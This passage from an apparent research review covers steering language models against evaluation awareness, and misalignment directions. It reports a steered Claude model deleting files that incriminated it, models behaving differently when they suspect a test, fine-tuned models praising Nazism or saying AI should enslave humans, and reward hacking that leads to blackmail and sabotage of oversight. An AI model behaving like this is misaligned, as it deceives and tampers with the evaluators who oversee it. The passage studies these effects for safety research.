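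In one scenario, the steered model deleted files that incriminated it. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can influence a model's behaviour even when the model does not state it. Anthropic notes that the steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

Steering raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the steered model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

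Anthropic repeated the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The model's system card, as quoted in the online discussion *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that only the contrast between testing and conversation had much effect. Subtracting it reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misbehaviour, to a rate higher than that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. The outside evaluator Apollo Research had found no serious misalignment in early versions of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided its tests could provide little evidence either way without much more work. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also suppressed awareness of being tested in its tests of Claude Mythos.

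### Are random features a good enough control?

Anthropic also subtracted ten random sparse-autoencoder features from Sonnet 4.5, at the same strength it had used for the selected features. Mentions of tests fell less than with the selected features, and the model took no harmful actions. This is evidence that the selected features matter, but the four contrast vectors had different lengths, so the random features are not a matched control for them.

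Vectors built from unrelated contrasts may be a stricter control. In *Reproducing Steering Against Evaluation Awareness in a Large Open-Weight Model*, Read and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a Chinese open model, in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Some vectors unrelated to testing affected its behaviour as much as the awareness vectors did. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary by Smith, gives the example of a contrast between placing a book on the bottom shelf and placing it on the top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent mentions of a test and no blackmail.

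If steering with a contrast about bookshelves can also increase misbehaviour, an increase after steering does not show that awareness of being tested had been restraining the model. Foo and Lee's directions between groups of harmless prompts are one suitable control.

Steering with features named for other traits can also change evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features.

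### Recognition without a statement

Most of these studies measure awareness by what the model writes, but steering could stop a model from mentioning a test that it still recognises. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI figures for two Claude models that show recognition and mention can diverge. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking the model is not a reliable measure either, since the question may itself make the model suspect a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

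Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use type hints in tests. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 65.3 points more often. Zhuang and Aranguri found something similar when they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before a sentence about being tested. In 66% of continuations, the model still expressed the same kind of awareness, so the recognition probably began before that sentence.

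For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to measure unstated awareness with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering reduced the level of awareness indicated by the oracle's answers, but it remained fairly high. A participant in the discussion that Ivanov started pointed out that the oracle might have inferred from other information in the activations that the scenario was a test.

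Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave remarks about tests out of its reasoning. They then steered the model with the vector that Zhuang and Aranguri used. The table shows the share of replies that contained the sign.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards testing | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is not a test |
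|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering towards deployment almost eliminated the sign of test awareness on harmful requests, but 90.6% of answers to academic questions still contained it. So the vector can suppress one form of recognition while leaving another largely in place. Adding a sentence to the prompt was much more effective.

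The vector was also a poor detector. Just before the model began reasoning, the component along the vector predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49 on three of four sets of prompts, no better than guessing. It scored 0.93 on the fourth, but the prompt's opening word alone scored 0.97 on that set. Donnelly and colleagues tried other probes and two other interpretability methods, and none was reliable. In this model, the vector could be used to control awareness but hardly to detect it, the reverse of what Nyoma found for deception. An evaluator cannot conclude from a low reading along the vector that a model is unaware of a test.

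The sign is itself an imperfect label, because it mostly indicates that the model has recognised an exam-style question and is a poor indicator of whether the model suspects a safety test. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), and was slightly less likely to appear where the original model had suspected that someone was evaluating its behaviour (−0.09).

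### Subtraction, ablation and training

Researchers have extracted directions for test awareness from many models. In several of these models, they added or subtracted the directions, which changed how often the models mentioned tests and sometimes how they behaved. These experiments did not use directional or mean-reset ablation. Subtraction can push activations outside their normal range, as it did in experiments on refusal, so the harmful actions that followed subtraction are only suggestive evidence that good behaviour in tests depends on awareness.

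For awareness, the third step would be to train a model to behave equally well when someone suppresses its belief that it is being tested. None of these studies tried this. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of the final Sonnet 4.5 with a version from earlier in its training. Subtracting the same kinds of vectors caused more harmful actions in the earlier version than in the final one, which suggests that some of the later improvement did not depend on awareness.

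## Emergent misalignment: a direction for broadly bad behaviour

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful examples in one narrow area also starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. It covers many kinds of behaviour, whereas refusal, deception and awareness of being tested are each one kind. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked ordinary questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only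 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

Insecure code alone does not cause the effect, since the model did not become broadly misaligned when the training requests openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal. Models trained on insecure code typically refused harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. A misalignment direction should therefore be more than the reverse of the refusal direction.

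The effect varies widely between models. Betley and colleagues saw it in about half of GPT-4.1's answers, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Most studies of its mechanism use open models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 or 70 for coherence.

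### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Most of the contrast sets described so far vary the text. Fine-tuning also allows researchers to keep the text fixed and vary the model:

d = average over prompts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts cancels out differences in topic and wording between prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison with a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on incorrect advice, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned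 versions.

However, the difference between two models includes everything that fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared such pairs on the first few tokens of random web text and could often identify the training topic. When researchers added the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. A direction from a matched pair may therefore represent finance as well as misalignment. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace of the training topic.

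Another approach is to compare a fine-tuned model's aligned and misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that in 2025 Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and used directions from some models to suppress misalignment in others.

### Tracing the direction to attention heads

Two models could have similar directions but produce them with different components. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each answer. At each layer, they used the difference in means between the misaligned and aligned answers as the direction.

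All three models processed the same answers, which the medical model had generated. Because the models also started from the same weights, their directions would probably be similar even if fine-tuning had affected them differently. The next step is more informative because it measures what fine-tuning changed.

At layer 23 of 36, fine-tuning had moved the activations at the last prompt token slightly towards the misalignment direction, raising the cosine by 0.07 to 0.09. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ran the original model and replaced the output of one head with the same head's output from a fine-tuned model. Each head's score was

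cos(activation with the head replaced, direction) − cos(original activation, direction)

They scored all 368 heads before that layer. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, which would almost never happen by chance. The other two differed between models, and the full rankings correlated only moderately (0.46 to 0.60). Inserting each model's top five heads into the original model reproduced about a fifth of the medical model's shift towards the direction and about half of the shift in the other two.

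Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the substitution. While each fine-tuned model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The random heads in the table came from the same layers as the top five.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
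| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before, so incoherent text does not explain the drop. Some misalignment remained in every model, which means other components also contribute. The test used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each.

The models had three of their top five heads in common, so a separate test examined those three alone. It measured how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. In the finance model, this preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the original model's. Inserting the medical model's heads gave −0.037, which recovered about 59% of the difference. The other five transfers between models recovered 83% to 119% on average, so the shared heads are at least partly interchangeable.

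### A shared mechanism or a shared format?

All three datasets consist of harmful advice to a user, so the models may share a mechanism for giving bad advice rather than one for misalignment in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested directions from other kinds of training data. In OLMo-3.1 32B, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04, which makes them almost perpendicular. Format alone explained part of the gap. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5 32B on it, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical one.

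Li and colleagues also ablated these directions in the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The paper reports no control direction for this test. Still, the result is strong evidence that a direction from one misaligned model won't necessarily repair another.

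*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a single misalignment score can hide differences that a direction might reflect.

### Removing directions during and after fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences between the two runs gave a set of four directions for each subject area. The sets for different subject areas overlapped far more than random sets would.

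Removing such directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the misalignment directions to the original model raised the share from zero to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no such effect. But when Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The model seems to need these directions to become misaligned in this kind of training, but to depend on them much less afterwards.

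Removing the direction during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which may be why the bad behaviour did not spread. Nadaf warns that the evidence for this is weak, because the same alignment scores measured both the narrow and the broad behaviour.

A feature that causes misalignment may not be useful for removing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered four open models with single features. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that caused the most misalignment when added failed to suppress it across subject areas when subtracted.

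### Removing weights

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* removes individual weights instead of directions, which is called *pruning*. For each weight w, the researchers calculated how setting it to zero would affect the loss L on a harmful answer:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about the negative of this score. If w is 0.2 and the gradient ∂L/∂w is −3, the score is −0.6, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores but kept those that mattered most for ordinary instructions.

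Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, substantially reduced harmful output. With refusals disabled and the start of a harmful reply supplied, this model's harm score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 out of 1. Removing weights selected for one kind of harm also reduced others. For example, removing those for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

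The researchers then repeated the procedure for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on harmful advice, used its answers to select weights, pruned those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again. Misalignment fell in all three models and all three subject areas, and pruning weights selected from one area often reduced misalignment after training on another. Pruning random weights of similar size had no such effect. The pruned models still learned the narrow bad advice about as well as unpruned ones, so pruning seems to have specifically limited the spread of bad behaviour beyond that advice.

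Two versions of the study differ on how harmful output relates to emergent misalignment. The ICML 2026 abstract, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, says that the concentration of the weights responsible for harmful output explains emergent misalignment. The longer version calls the two problems distinct, because removing those weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. That result supports the weaker conclusion that each problem depends on a small set of weights, though not necessarily the same set.

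### What pruning and ablation can each show

Pruning can show which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Removing weights from five to seven neighbouring layers was enough to disable refusal in the three models tested. Disabling harmful output required removing weights from half the layers in Llama, and no block of that size was enough in either Qwen model. Ablating a direction at every layer cannot reveal this difference. Pruning also works when no single direction accounts for the behaviour, and it can test whether later training depends on particular weights.

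Ablation is better than pruning weights for testing what information a model uses. It removes a known component of the activations, whichever weights produced it, and researchers can add the same component back to test whether it is sufficient to cause the behaviour. Pruning has no equivalent test, because a model that keeps only the pruned weights cannot function. A list of weights also doesn't show what they represent.

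Removing directions from the weight updates can also affect behaviour differently from removing them from the activations. When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates, misalignment barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). A direction that matters in the activations may therefore be a poor guide to which weights to edit.

### Misalignment from ordinary training

Researchers who deliberately cause emergent misalignment know which training produced it and have a copy of the model from just before that training. A developer who suspects misalignment in a new model may also have earlier versions, but these differ from the new model in skills, knowledge and style as well. The difference in activations between the new model and an earlier version would mix all of these with any misalignment.

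More realistic training also tends to produce weaker or narrower effects. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

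Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to ordinary training by using reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat. Only the models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other settings, for example through blackmail. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but showed about as little misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Comparing models that cheated with and without this prompt could help separate misalignment from cheating itself, but the study did not extract directions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) detected early signs of cheating in activations during similar training, but showed only that these signs correlated with broader misalignment.

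Developers may not always need a matched pair, because an honesty direction can be extracted without examples of misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted one from Llama 3.3 70B before fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice. Steering the misaligned model with this direction roughly halved its misalignment rate, from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

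### Extraction, removal and defence

Researchers have extracted misalignment directions from matched models, from aligned and misaligned answers, and from models that had not yet become misaligned. They have tested both adding and ablating these directions, whereas the studies of traits such as corrigibility only added or subtracted the traits' directions. Ablation reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models but did not eliminate it.

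The third step is only partly complete. Removing directions during fine-tuning protects a model only while the developer controls its training. Pruning beforehand is closer to a lasting defence, because the pruned model resisted later training on harmful advice, including some from other subject areas. Nadaf also removed the directions from a model's weights, but adding them to its activations restored the misaligned tendency to the same strength as in the unedited model. None of these studies trained a model to stay aligned while someone adds a misalignment direction.
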